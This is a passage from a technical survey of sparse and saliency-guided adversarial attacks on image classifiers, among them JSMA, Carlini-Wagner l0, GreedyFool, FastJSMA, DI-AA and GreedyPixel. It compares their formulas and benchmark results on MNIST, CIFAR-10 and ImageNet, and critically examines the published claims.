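The attacker chooses a target class t and computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class output with respect to every input feature. For a 28×28 MNIST digit and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues differentiate the logits, or raw class scores. If Zⱼ is the logit of class j, the attack reduces the ten derivatives for feature i to two numbers:

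uᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

vᵢ = Σ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes j other than t

So uᵢ is the rate at which the target's score rises as the feature gets brighter, and vᵢ is the same rate for the total of all the other scores. The saliency of the feature is

sᵢ = uᵢ · |vᵢ| if uᵢ > 0 and vᵢ < 0, and otherwise sᵢ = 0

The two sign conditions require that brightening the feature raises the target's score and lowers the total score of the other classes. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs, summing u and v separately over the two pixels before it applies the formula. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has u = 5 and v = 0.1, and another has u = −0.5 and v = −6. Each pixel alone has a saliency of zero, but together they have u = 4.5 and v = −5.9, for a saliency of 26.55.

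Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian on the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Raise both by a fixed amount θ = 1, which turns them white whatever their values were.
4. Remove both from the list of candidates.

The attack stops when the classifier outputs the target class, when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, or when no candidates are left. It never tests whether a particular change helped and never undoes one. A second version darkens pixels instead, with both sign conditions reversed.

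Papernot and colleagues ran 270,000 attacks with the brightening version, targeting all nine wrong classes for each of 30,000 MNIST images and changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. In an online study, people correctly read 95.3% of unaltered digits and 90% of altered digits in which no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed. The darkening version succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs, but a simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black.

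These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend heavily on the network. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on two versions of LeNet-5. JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time on the version with 98.94% test accuracy, close to the original result, but only 87.3% of the time on the version with 99.49% test accuracy.

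### A ranking of sensitivity toward a class

JSMA is gradient-based because its ranking is computed entirely from derivatives, and explanation-guided because the ranking determines which pixels change. Papernot and colleagues adapted the ranking from saliency maps that others had used to visualise classifiers. It measures sensitivity toward a chosen class and is a poor measure of what each pixel contributes to the current prediction. A picture of a 4 has nine such rankings, one for each wrong digit. A black background pixel can come first in any of them, although its contribution relative to a black baseline is zero.

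The Jacobian saliency map is closest to ordinary gradient saliency when the attacker differentiates probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities sum to 1, so any increase in the target's probability equals the total decrease in the other classes' probabilities, and vᵢ = −uᵢ. The two sign conditions are then equivalent, and a pixel with positive uᵢ has saliency uᵢ². The best pair is the two pixels with the largest uᵢ, so the attacker can find it by sorting the pixels instead of searching over pairs.

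Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, turned JSMA into an untargeted attack by making it lower the score of the correct class instead of raising the score of a target. When it uses class probabilities, this version brightens the two pixels that lower the correct class's probability fastest. This is gradient saliency for the correct class, except that pixels can change in only one direction. They also proposed a "maximal" version that considers every class and both directions of change in each round. On MNIST, the maximal version changed 14.9 pixels on average and needed only one run per image.

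JSMA's ranking may not describe the features a network uses to recognise a class, although some authors treat it that way. Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on an all-black image, found that the results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits, and concluded that the maps identify features relevant to each class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with attacks that needed smaller changes, and none of the results was recognisable. The digit shapes may therefore reflect how JSMA searches more than the least evidence the network needs to classify an image as a digit.

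### Which rival classes count

When the attacker uses logits, vᵢ gives equal weight to every class other than the target, including classes with no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner point out that JSMA may therefore reject a pixel if brightening it raises the target's score by 10 but the least likely class's score by 15. They used this to explain why JSMA failed on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that their own ℓ2 attack broke. Distillation makes the logits about 100 times larger, which they argue makes the problem worse.

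Wiyatno and Xu got the opposite result. On distilled networks for three datasets, every logit version of the attack succeeded on at least 95.6% of images, while the probability versions succeeded on 5% at most. The probability versions' failure is unsurprising, because their gradients vanish on such confident networks. In the logit versions, multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every saliency by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Larger logits therefore can't explain why a logit version would fail, although distillation might change the network in other ways. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had themselves shown, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that a modified JSMA works against the defence. They shrank the logits before converting them to probabilities and made two other minor changes, and the attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing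 4.7% of the pixels.

It is also unclear whether logits or probabilities work better on undefended networks. Papernot and colleagues preferred logits because converting them to probabilities produces extreme derivatives. But on MNIST, with the easiest target for each image, Wiyatno and Xu needed 52.0 changes with logits and 17.9 with probabilities.

Combey and colleagues combine the two by weighting the gradient of each rival's logit by that rival's present probability. They justify this with the derivative of the target's log-probability, where Fₖ is the probability of class k:

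∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, summed over the classes k other than t

A targeted PGD attack on cross-entropy follows this gradient. Weighted JSMA ranks pixels by the product of the gradient's two parts, without the factor 1 − Fₜ, while PGD uses their difference. A second version, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much brighter the pixel can get. The original JSMA ignores this limit, so it can use one of its changes on a pixel that is already nearly white.

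The table gives their results on correctly classified test images, with a limit of 112 changed features. For CIFAR-10, each colour value counts as a separate feature. The averages cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
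| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the probability weights, and accounting for how far each pixel can still change adds another one or two percentage points. Both changes make the ranking closer to the gain each pixel can actually provide.

### The cost of scoring pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs and a CIFAR-10 image about 4.7 million. An ImageNet photo at 299×299 pixels has 268,203 colour values and so about 36 billion pairs, which the attack would have to rescore in every round. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet, and when they removed the search over pairs, its success rate fell sharply. They therefore recorded a 0% success rate on ImageNet, which reflects the amount of computation required and doesn't measure how good the ranking is on large photos.

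Two backward passes are enough to compute the saliency map exactly, whatever the number of classes, because the formula uses only u, the gradient of the target class's score, and v, the gradient of the sum of the other classes' scores. The full Jacobian, which people often blame for the attack's slowness, is therefore unnecessary. The search over pairs of features is harder to avoid, but an attacker can shorten it. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) describes a variant that considers only pairs containing one of the k highest-ranked features, so the work grows with k times the number of features. This variant took as little as half the time of the original, with a comparable success rate.

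Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own ℓ0 attack on 1,000 images from each of the two smaller datasets, with no limit on the number of changes. Nearly every attack succeeded, so the attacks are compared by how many changes they needed. The three numbers in each cell are averages for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |
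| JSMA with logits | 20 / 56 / 180 | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |

For random targets, JSMA needed about three to eight times as many changes. The 180 pixels in the MNIST row are 23% of the image, well above the percentage at which participants in Papernot and colleagues' study began to misread digits.

### Starting from every pixel and removing the least useful

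JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to them, while the Carlini and Wagner ℓ0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it step by step. In each round, it runs their ℓ2 attack on the pixels still allowed to change, which gives a successful change δ. It then computes the gradient g of the attack's objective at the altered image and scores each pixel by

gᵢ · δᵢ

This estimates how much of the attack's progress came from pixel i. The attack freezes the pixel with the least effect at its original value and starts the next round from the previous solution. It ends when the ℓ2 attack no longer succeeds with the remaining pixels.

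The score is gradient times input with the clean image as the baseline, so it measures each pixel's contribution to the wrong prediction, whereas an ordinary explanation of the clean image measures contributions to the right one. Both the gradient and the pixel's change matter, because when Carlini and Wagner froze the pixels with the smallest changes and ignored the gradient, the attack needed 1.5 times as many pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that it is often easier to identify which changed pixels can be restored than which new ones to add.

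On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on every image against the Inception v3 network. It changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class counted as success, 410 when the target class was random, and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class. It was the first published targeted ℓ0 attack to work on ImageNet.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow, although estimates of how slow vary widely. Carlini and Wagner put it at two to ten times slower than their optimised JSMA. On CIFAR-10, Combey and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples with it, and 100 seconds with their own attacks. In their untargeted attacks on 1,000 images of traffic signs, Taylor JSMA took 11 minutes and succeeded on 96.9%, changing 15.9 features on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack took three days and succeeded on 97.8%, changing 13.6. Someone testing many models may therefore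 prefer Taylor JSMA, even though it changes about two more features per image.

### GreedyFool: add by gradient, then remove

In *GreedyFool*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) combine the two directions of search and also try to hide the changes. Before the attack starts, a generator network estimates how visible a change at each pixel would be. The generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell altered images from clean ones. The attack converts the estimates into weights of 0 for the 30% of pixels where a change would be most visible, 1 for the 25% where it would be least visible, and values in between for the rest.

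In the adding stage, the attack computes the gradient of the margin on the current image, multiplies it by the weights, and selects the pixels with the largest products. If pixels may change by half their range or more, it adds one pixel per round. It then adjusts all the pixels selected so far. A pixel chosen early can therefore get a new value later, which JSMA with θ = 1 doesn't allow. The stage ends when the predicted label changes.

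In the removal stage, the attack takes the selected pixel with the smallest change, restores its original value, and tries several strengths for the remaining changes. If any of these images still fools the classifier, the pixel keeps its original value. If none does, the attack marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next. Carlini and Wagner needed 1.5 times as many pixels when they chose by size of change alone, but this attack also checks each removal against the model and rejects any that would make the attack fail.

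On CIFAR-10, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, GreedyFool changed a median of 4 pixels. SparseFool, which uses a linear approximation of the boundary between classes, changed a median of 13, as did JSMA. GreedyFool took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with 1.19 for JSMA. When limited to ten pixels, GreedyFool had a success rate of 79.3%, compared with 42.1% for JSMA and 75.5% for PGD₀, a version of PGD that keeps only a fixed number of changed pixels. When limited to one pixel, PGD₀ did better, at 15.2% against GreedyFool's 12.4%.

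On ImageNet, GreedyFool changed a median of 27 pixels and SparseFool 80.5. Dong and colleagues didn't compare GreedyFool with the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack, which may have been harder to beat. GreedyFool changed a mean of 62 pixels on Inception v3, whereas Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean of 48 for untargeted attacks on the same architecture. The two groups used different images, so these results don't settle which attack is better, but they cast doubt on whether GreedyFool makes the sparsest changes.

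Dong and colleagues also measured what each part of the method adds, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 out of 255. Detectability is how accurately a separate network tells altered images from clean ones, where guessing would score 50%.

| Version | Mean pixels changed | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Adding stage only | 537 | 75.7% |
| With removal | 427 | 75.4% |
| With visibility weights | 607 | 68.5% |
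| With both | 552 | 67.9% |

About a fifth of the pixels that the plain gradient ranking selected were therefore unnecessary by the end, even though the attack recomputed the ranking every round. The visibility weights make the changes harder to detect, but the attack must change more pixels because the weights rule out some of the most effective ones.

The size of each pixel's change also matters more in a sparse attack than in a dense one. When Dong and colleagues replaced the gradient with its signs, as FGSM does, the mean number of changed pixels rose from 537 to 1,149. They suggest that a dense attack can do without the sizes because it adds up hundreds of thousands of small effects.

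### FastJSMA

The most recent attempt to make JSMA practical on large images is by Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, presented in 2025 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. It is an untargeted attack, and its main idea is "gradient decoupling". Instead of computing the Jacobian, it invents two sets of desired outputs and takes the gradient of a loss toward each. One set lowers the current class c and raises a trial class a, and the other lowers the current class and raises all the others. If the loss is half the squared error, N is the number of classes and f is the vector of outputs, the two gradients are

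g⁻ = ∇f_c − √N · ∇f_a

g⁺ = ∇f_c − Σ ∇fⱼ, summed over all classes j other than c

The attack divides each gradient by its average size, multiplies g⁻ by N, and ranks pixels by the sum of the two gradients. It repeats this for about √N trial classes, starting with the most probable, and stops at the first success.

FastJSMA's saliency is not mathematically equivalent to JSMA's, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way. JSMA multiplies its two quantities and rejects pixels that fail a sign condition, while FastJSMA adds them without sign conditions. That may be why FastJSMA doesn't need pairs of pixels, since a pixel with one strong effect and one slightly unfavourable effect still gets a high score. The factor N also makes g⁻ dominate. On ImageNet, g⁻ has 1,000 times the weight of g⁺, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the gradient of the current class's output compared with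 that of one rival class.

The table shows success rates and time per image on ResNet18 networks, with budgets of 8 pixels on the CIFAR datasets and 196 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| JSMA, untargeted | 43.8%, 11.8 ms | 43.9%, 61.2 ms | Out of memory |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.6%, 8.6 ms | 49.8%, 51.1 ms | Out of memory |
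| FastJSMA | 44.0%, 0.34 ms | 45.3%, 0.75 ms | 54.9%, 7.9 ms |

FastJSMA runs 35 times as fast as JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100, with about the same success rate. Weighted JSMA is slower but succeeds more often on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, FastJSMA's success rate falls to 35.8% with g⁻ alone and to 30.7% with g⁺ alone.

FastJSMA may not recompute its ranking after every change. Gao and colleagues write that it changes one pixel per iteration, but their analysis of the computation it needs counts only two gradient calculations. When they raised the limit from 2 pixels to 50, the time per image rose only from about 0.32 to 0.41 milliseconds. Computing new gradients after every pixel should have taken far longer, so much of the speed may come from using something close to a fixed ranking.

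The choice of attacks for comparison is a more serious weakness. Gao and colleagues compare FastJSMA only with JSMA, weighted JSMA and random pixels. They leave out the 2017 shortcut for the pair search and Taylor JSMA, which was the stronger attack in the paper from which they took weighted JSMA. They also leave out SparseFool, GreedyFool, PGD₀ and newer pixel-budget attacks such as Sparse-RS, sparse PGD and σ-zero. On CIFAR-10, GreedyFool succeeded 79.3% of the time with ten pixels, while FastJSMA succeeded 44.0% of the time with eight and 69.5% with fifty. The two studies attacked different networks, but JSMA had similar success rates in both (42.1% with ten pixels and 43.8% with eight), so the difference in networks probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

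## Rankings computed once: attacks ordered by integrated gradients, relevance or the clean-image gradient

An attacker who ranks the pixels only once, on the clean image, can use a slow attribution method such as integrated gradients, which would be slow to repeat after every change. However, the ranking may go out of date as the image changes, so attacks with a fixed ranking need another way to compensate for a poor order. Some use gradient steps to set the values of the selected pixels, and others test each change on the model.

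### IWA: ranking by integrated gradients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IWA*, proposed two untargeted white-box attacks that take their order from integrated gradients. Both compute the attribution for the correct class's logit, relative to a black image, and sort the values from highest score to lowest. Each colour value counts separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The attacks then use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to minimise

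Z(x′) + c · ‖x′ − x‖ₚ

where Z is the correct class's logit, p is 1 or 2, and the constant c sets the penalty for large changes. A mask blocks changes to any value outside the selected set. The ranking decides which values may change, and the gradient decides the direction and size of each change.

The first attack, IFPA, selects a preset number of top-ranked values and optimises them together. With the ℓ2 penalty, it succeeded on more than 90% of images when it could change 55 values on MNIST or just over 190 on CIFAR-10. The second attack, IUA, starts with the top-ranked value and adds the next one each round until the label changes or no values remain.

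Changing the values that contribute most to a prediction does not necessarily change the prediction, as the four-pixel example showed, although Wang and colleagues reason that it must. The same problem arises on MNIST. With a black baseline, every black background pixel scores zero, so IUA selects these pixels only after it has selected every value with a positive score. But JSMA succeeded on MNIST mainly by brightening pixels, and most pixels in MNIST images are black.

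The table compares IUA with three gradient attacks. DeepFool repeatedly steps toward the nearest class boundary, which it estimates with a linear approximation.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | MNIST ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IUA, ℓ2 penalty | 99.27% | 83 | 14.6 | 83.24% | 283 | 26.8 |
| IUA, ℓ1 penalty | 96.68% | 333 | 31.3 | 78.00% | 348 | 41.9 |
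| Carlini–Wagner | 99.22% | 774 | 19.8 | 91.59% | 3,055 | 50.2 |
| PGD | 93.90% | 784 | 28.0 | 89.87% | 3,072 | 67.0 |
| DeepFool | 54.00% | 784 | 19.1 | 52.63% | 3,072 | 51.2 |

IUA changed far fewer values than the others, but on CIFAR-10 it succeeded less often than PGD, Carlini–Wagner and IFPA. The comparison with IFPA is surprising because IUA can go on to change the whole image.

The ℓ2 distances can't be in ordinary pixel units. If every value lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images is 55.4, yet PGD averages 67.0. Wang and colleagues first standardised the images by subtracting the average value and dividing by the standard deviation. The gradient attacks probably then forced the standardised values into the range from 0 to 1, which alters almost the whole image before any attack begins. By a rough estimate, this step alone would change an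 MNIST digit by a total (ℓ1) of a little over 400, and the reported totals are 434 for DeepFool and 446 for Carlini–Wagner. Most of the distance may therefore come from the preprocessing, in which case the table is not evidence that IWA makes smaller changes than gradient attacks.

### DI-AA: a mask that grows in order of relevance

Three of the same researchers then replaced integrated gradients with deep Taylor decomposition. The attack that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *DI-AA*, describe works as follows:

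1. Compute the deep Taylor relevance of every value for the correct class, on the clean image.
2. Sort the values from most to least relevant, and start with a mask that blocks them all.
3. Unblock the next value in the order.
4. Take up to T gradient steps on the same objective as IWA, with the ℓ2 penalty. Only unblocked values change, and all values stay between 0 and 1.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise keep the changes and go back to step 3.

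The order is fixed, but every unblocked value keeps changing in later rounds, so the attack can correct an early change that was too small or went the wrong way. The attack also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues use T = 17 on CIFAR-10, where the attack changes 486 values on average, so a typical image needs about 8,000 gradient steps.

DI-AA gives three reasons for dropping integrated gradients: its scores depend on a baseline, its accuracy depends on how many points it samples, and its scores do not add up to the model's output. The third reason needs correcting, because Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline. A black baseline image usually gives a class probability near zero, so for probabilities the sum is close to the output itself. For logits, which DI-AA uses, the baseline's output may be larger,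 and sampling too few points adds further error. But an attack that uses only the order of the scores does not need them to add up to any particular total.

Deep Taylor decomposition also needs a reference point, the root point around which it expands each neuron's relevance. Montavon and colleagues call the root point the one free variable in a Taylor decomposition, so the method replaces the choice of one baseline image with a choice at every layer. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) showed that the result has much the same form as gradient times input if the root points stay the same when a layer's input changes slightly. It also showed that root points allowed to vary with the input can be chosen to produce any explanation.

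Some common versions of the method have a more practical flaw. Sixt and Landgraf recount earlier work by Sixt and others, which found that certain rules give the same map even after the network's last layer is randomised. These rules pass relevance backwards through matrices with only positive entries. Multiplying many such matrices gives nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point, so choosing a different class to explain changes only the map's overall scale. Arras and colleagues disputed that deep Taylor explanations have this problem, but Sixt and Landgraf re-examined the Arras study and were not persuaded.

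If DI-AA's maps have the flaw, its ranking is the same for every class and mostly follows edges and other simple image structure. Wang and colleagues don't specify their root points, so it is hard to tell whether the maps have it. In their example, a handwritten 2, the relevance is concentrated around the digit, but an edge map would also be concentrated there.

They also consider it an advantage that deep Taylor relevance is never negative. But this means an attacker can't use it to identify pixels that count against the correct class, which can be the best ones to strengthen.

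### Does DI-AA beat AutoAttack?

Wang and colleagues tested DI-AA on undefended networks and on networks trained with TRADES, a defence that trains on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 they got these results:

| Attack | Undefended: success | Values changed | ℓ2 | TRADES: success | Values changed | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-AA | 99.94% | 486 | 1.57 | 100.00% | 439 | 5.48 |
| IWA | 98.98% | 182 | 10.11 | 98.52% | 247 | 5.84 |
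| Carlini–Wagner | 99.98% | 3,072 | 0.14 | 99.99% | 3,072 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 100.00% | 3,066 | 1.32 | 98.46% | 3,060 | 6.20 |
| PGD | 98.41% | 3,053 | 15.35 | 98.53% | 3,056 | 15.42 |

And on MNIST:

| Attack | Undefended: success | Values changed | ℓ2 | TRADES: success | Values changed | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-AA | 100.00% | 100 | 3.14 | 9.08% | 167 | 3.58 |
| IWA | 99.83% | 44 | 10.72 | 8.64% | 626 | 7.28 |
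| Carlini–Wagner | 100.00% | 757 | 1.13 | 4.26% | 784 | 1.02 |
| AutoAttack | 100.00% | 728 | 5.42 | 6.53% | 647 | 6.15 |
| PGD | 93.23% | 479 | 6.26 | 1.79% | 483 | 6.28 |

A third dataset, NSL-KDD, contains network traffic records with 122 features. Against the undefended model, DI-AA succeeded on every record and changed 19 features on average, while AutoAttack succeeded on 44.55% of records.

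Wang and colleagues conclude that DI-AA breaks TRADES models with the highest success rate, ahead of AutoAttack. Its success rates are the highest or tied for highest, but the attacks did not share a common limit on how much they could change the image. DI-AA has no fixed limit. It continues until the label changes or it has unblocked every value, and its ℓ2 penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them. AutoAttack has a fixed limit, which Wang and colleagues do not report, but the average changes give a lower bound. On the CIFAR-10 TRADES model, AutoAttack's total (ℓ1) change averages 28/255 per altered value, so its limit must have been at least that, more than three times the usual 8/255. On the undefended model its average was only 5.5/255, so the limit probably differed between the two models. PGD's average on the undefended model was 69/255.

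Without a limit on the size of the change, a 100% success rate is a weak result, because a large enough change will fool any classifier. On the CIFAR-10 TRADES model, the Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeded on nearly every image, with changes about a sixth as long as DI-AA's. On both CIFAR-10 models, another attack did better than DI-AA on each distance that Wang and colleagues measured. IWA changed fewer values, and Carlini–Wagner's changes were smaller in total size and Euclidean length.

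The MNIST TRADES model is the best case for DI-AA, which succeeded there on 9.08% of images, compared with 6.53% for AutoAttack, and also changed the fewest values. But DI-AA had no limit on how much it could change the image. An attacker with that much freedom could draw a different digit, which would almost always fool a classifier that is 99.52% accurate. DI-AA's failure on more than 90% of images must therefore come from its optimiser getting stuck. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also has no budget, did even worse. The comparison can't establish which attack is stronger, because it measures which search got stuck slightly less often, and AutoAttack was also under an additional limit.

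It also can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the gradient steps. A direct test would run the same loop with the values in random order, or sorted by the plain gradient, and count how many values each version has to alter. Wang and colleagues tried neither. The only other attack in their comparison that alters only a few values is IWA, which took much larger steps. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, IWA changed each altered value by 0.47 on average, compared with 0.065 for DI-AA. IWA may have needed fewer values because of its larger steps rather than a better ranking. On the undefended MNIST model, IWA's average change was 1.39 per altered value, which is impossible if all values stay between 0 and 1, so that comparison was not on equal terms either.

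The comparison also left out attacks built for ℓ0 budgets. On a different network, the CIFAR-10 one that Combey and colleagues attacked, Taylor JSMA succeeded almost as often as DI-AA and changed about a thirteenth as many values. JSMA turns each value fully on, so the two attacks make very different kinds of change. Still, the 486 values that DI-AA changed are not a small number for an attack whose main advantage over Carlini–Wagner is that it changes fewer values.

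DI-AA shows that an attack can change only about a sixth of an image's values, in an order fixed in advance, and still succeed nearly always on an undefended network. It is still unclear whether ordering the values by relevance works better than any other order.

### Transfer to other defended models

Wang and colleagues also used their CIFAR-10 images to attack seven defended models, treated as black boxes. The models come from papers by Ding (2019), Carmon (2019), Gowal (2021), Augustin (2020), Rebuffi (2021), Jingfeng Zhang (2020) and Hongyang Zhang (2019), whose paper introduced TRADES. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean images and how many percentage points it lost under each attack.

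| Model | Clean accuracy | Lost to DI-AA | Lost to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | 88.02% | 30.54 | 30.41 |
| Carmon | 89.69% | 20.01 | 16.55 |
| Gowal | 88.51% | 19.36 | 12.09 |
| Augustin | 92.41% | 15.69 | 23.83 |
| Rebuffi | 89.05% | 24.37 | 13.68 |
| J. Zhang | 89.36% | 23.03 | 18.61 |
| H. Zhang (TRADES) | 84.92% | 16.94 | 31.84 |

DI-AA reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack on five of the seven models, though the difference is negligible for Ding's. AutoAttack reduced it more on the other two, by 8 and 15 points. The average loss over all seven is 21.4 points for DI-AA and 21.0 for AutoAttack, so the two attacks transferred about equally well. Wang and colleagues call this a fall in "robust accuracy", but they use that phrase for a defended model's accuracy on clean images. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner images on the TRADES model, which lost only 6.99 points. The Carlini–Wagner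 attack makes the smallest changes, and images that barely cross one model's decision boundary often fail to cross another's.

### GreedyPixel: a fixed order with every change tested

A different group, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, kept the fixed order but replaced the gradient steps with trial and error. The attack needs two models. One is the target, which the attacker can query for class scores. The other is a surrogate, a separate classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. On the clean image, the attacker takes the gradient g of the surrogate's margin and scores pixel i by adding up its sizes over the three colours:

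sᵢ = |gᵢ,red| + |gᵢ,green| + |gᵢ,blue|

This is gradient saliency for the margin, summed over channels. The attack goes through the pixels from highest score to lowest. For each pixel, it sends the target the eight images made by moving each of the three colours up or down by ε. It keeps the change that gives the lowest margin if that margin is lower than before, and otherwise leaves the pixel alone. If it reaches the end of the list, it starts again from the top. It stops when the margin becomes negative or the queries run out.

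Trying only the two extremes for each colour is a sensible shortcut, because Wang and colleagues found that 70.43% of the changes in 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack were at the limit. With this shortcut, one pass through a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and one through a 224×224 ImageNet photo takes about 401,000.

The GreedyPixel paper describes the attack as working without gradients. The attack chooses pixel values without them, but it uses the surrogate's gradients to order the pixels. If the attacker has the target's own gradients, the target can serve as the surrogate, and the attack becomes white-box. The paper also states that after one full pass, no single-pixel change can lower the target's margin further. This holds only if the attack accepted no changes during that pass, because each accepted change can alter the effect of changing pixels it has already visited.

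With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 20,000 queries, black-box GreedyPixel succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against an undefended network, using 1,997 queries on average. MCG, an attack that trains a generator to produce the changes, succeeded on 99.5% with 745 queries. On ImageNet, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of images against a ResNet-50, 37.8% against a vision transformer and 84.7% against a VGG19. GFCS, which also combines a surrogate with queries, was the next best attack on all three, with 42.2%, 24.0% and 71.5%. GreedyPixel's success was lower on ImageNet because 20,000 queries are enough for only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in each image. With 400,000 queries, its success against the ResNet-50 rose to 99.9%.

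The comparison with gradient attacks is closer than one might expect. White-box GreedyPixel, APGD (the improved PGD inside AutoAttack) and AutoAttack itself all succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against the undefended network. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, also at 4/255, the success rates were:

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 16.7% | 14.2% | 21.8% |
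| GreedyPixel, white-box | 16.5% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | 16.4% | 14.0% | 21.3% |

GreedyPixel and AutoAttack had the same ℓ∞ budget, unlike the attacks in DI-AA's comparison. Even without the target's gradients, GreedyPixel came within half a percentage point of AutoAttack, though it never beat it. The ranking affects how quickly GreedyPixel reaches its final result but has little effect on the result itself, because 20,000 queries are enough to visit every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image more than twice. Running time grows quickly with image size. Against the ImageNet ResNet-50, white-box GreedyPixel took 23.2 seconds per image, compared with 2.6 for AutoAttack.

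GreedyPixel changes fewer pixels than AutoAttack because it stops as soon as the label flips. In one study, 30 participants judged 46 of 50 white-box GreedyPixel examples on CIFAR-10 indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 32 of 50 for AutoAttack.

Without an ℓ∞ limit, GreedyPixel becomes a sparse attack. It succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 98.7% for BruSLe, a black-box sparse attack. The comparison is uneven, because BruSLe could change only 10 pixels, while GreedyPixel used 318 queries on average, enough to change up to about 40. GreedyPixel does much worse under a strict pixel limit. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limited a white-box version to its top 20 pixels, nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models still classified 48% to 69% of images correctly.

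Wang and colleagues also tried the sparse version on two commercial image-recognition services, Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition. They used at most 400 queries per image, which limited the attack to 50 changed pixels. Confidence in the correct label fell substantially, in some cases to zero. They show examples but give no success rate.

### How much the order is worth

GreedyPixel's evaluation includes a control run with the pixels in random order, which DI-AA's evaluation lacked. The rest of the attack stayed the same, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and up to 20,000 queries. Wang and colleagues tried three surrogates on each dataset, and the middle row combines the results.

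| Source of the order | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient | 1,510 | 86.1% | 7,826 |
| Another model's gradient | 1,997 to 2,052 | 57.6% to 60.0% | 13,152 to 13,563 |
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9% | 14,149 |

On CIFAR-10 every version succeeded on every image, and ranking by the target model's own gradient took about a third fewer queries than a random order. On ImageNet, where the attack could reach only 5% of the pixels, the same ranking raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. A ranking from another model raised it by 3 to 5 points, and with 1,000 images the smallest of these gains could be due to chance.

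A fixed gradient ranking is therefore useful when the attack will run out of queries or pixels before it has tried everything and the gradient comes from the right model. If the attack can continue until it succeeds, a random order is often good enough. DI-AA can continue in this way, so its high success rates are probably not due to its relevance ranking, though the ranking may have reduced the number of values it changed.

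All the surrogates in the table were adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues conclude that such surrogates work better than ordinary ones, but they didn't test any ordinary surrogates. They used random orders in their place, which assumes that an ordinary model's gradient carries no information about the target's.

They also tried refreshing the ranking every N pixels and starting again from the top. This lowered the success rate:

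| White-box or black-box | Refresh every 100 | Every 300 | Every 500 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 97.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Black-box | 40.0% | 91.6% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

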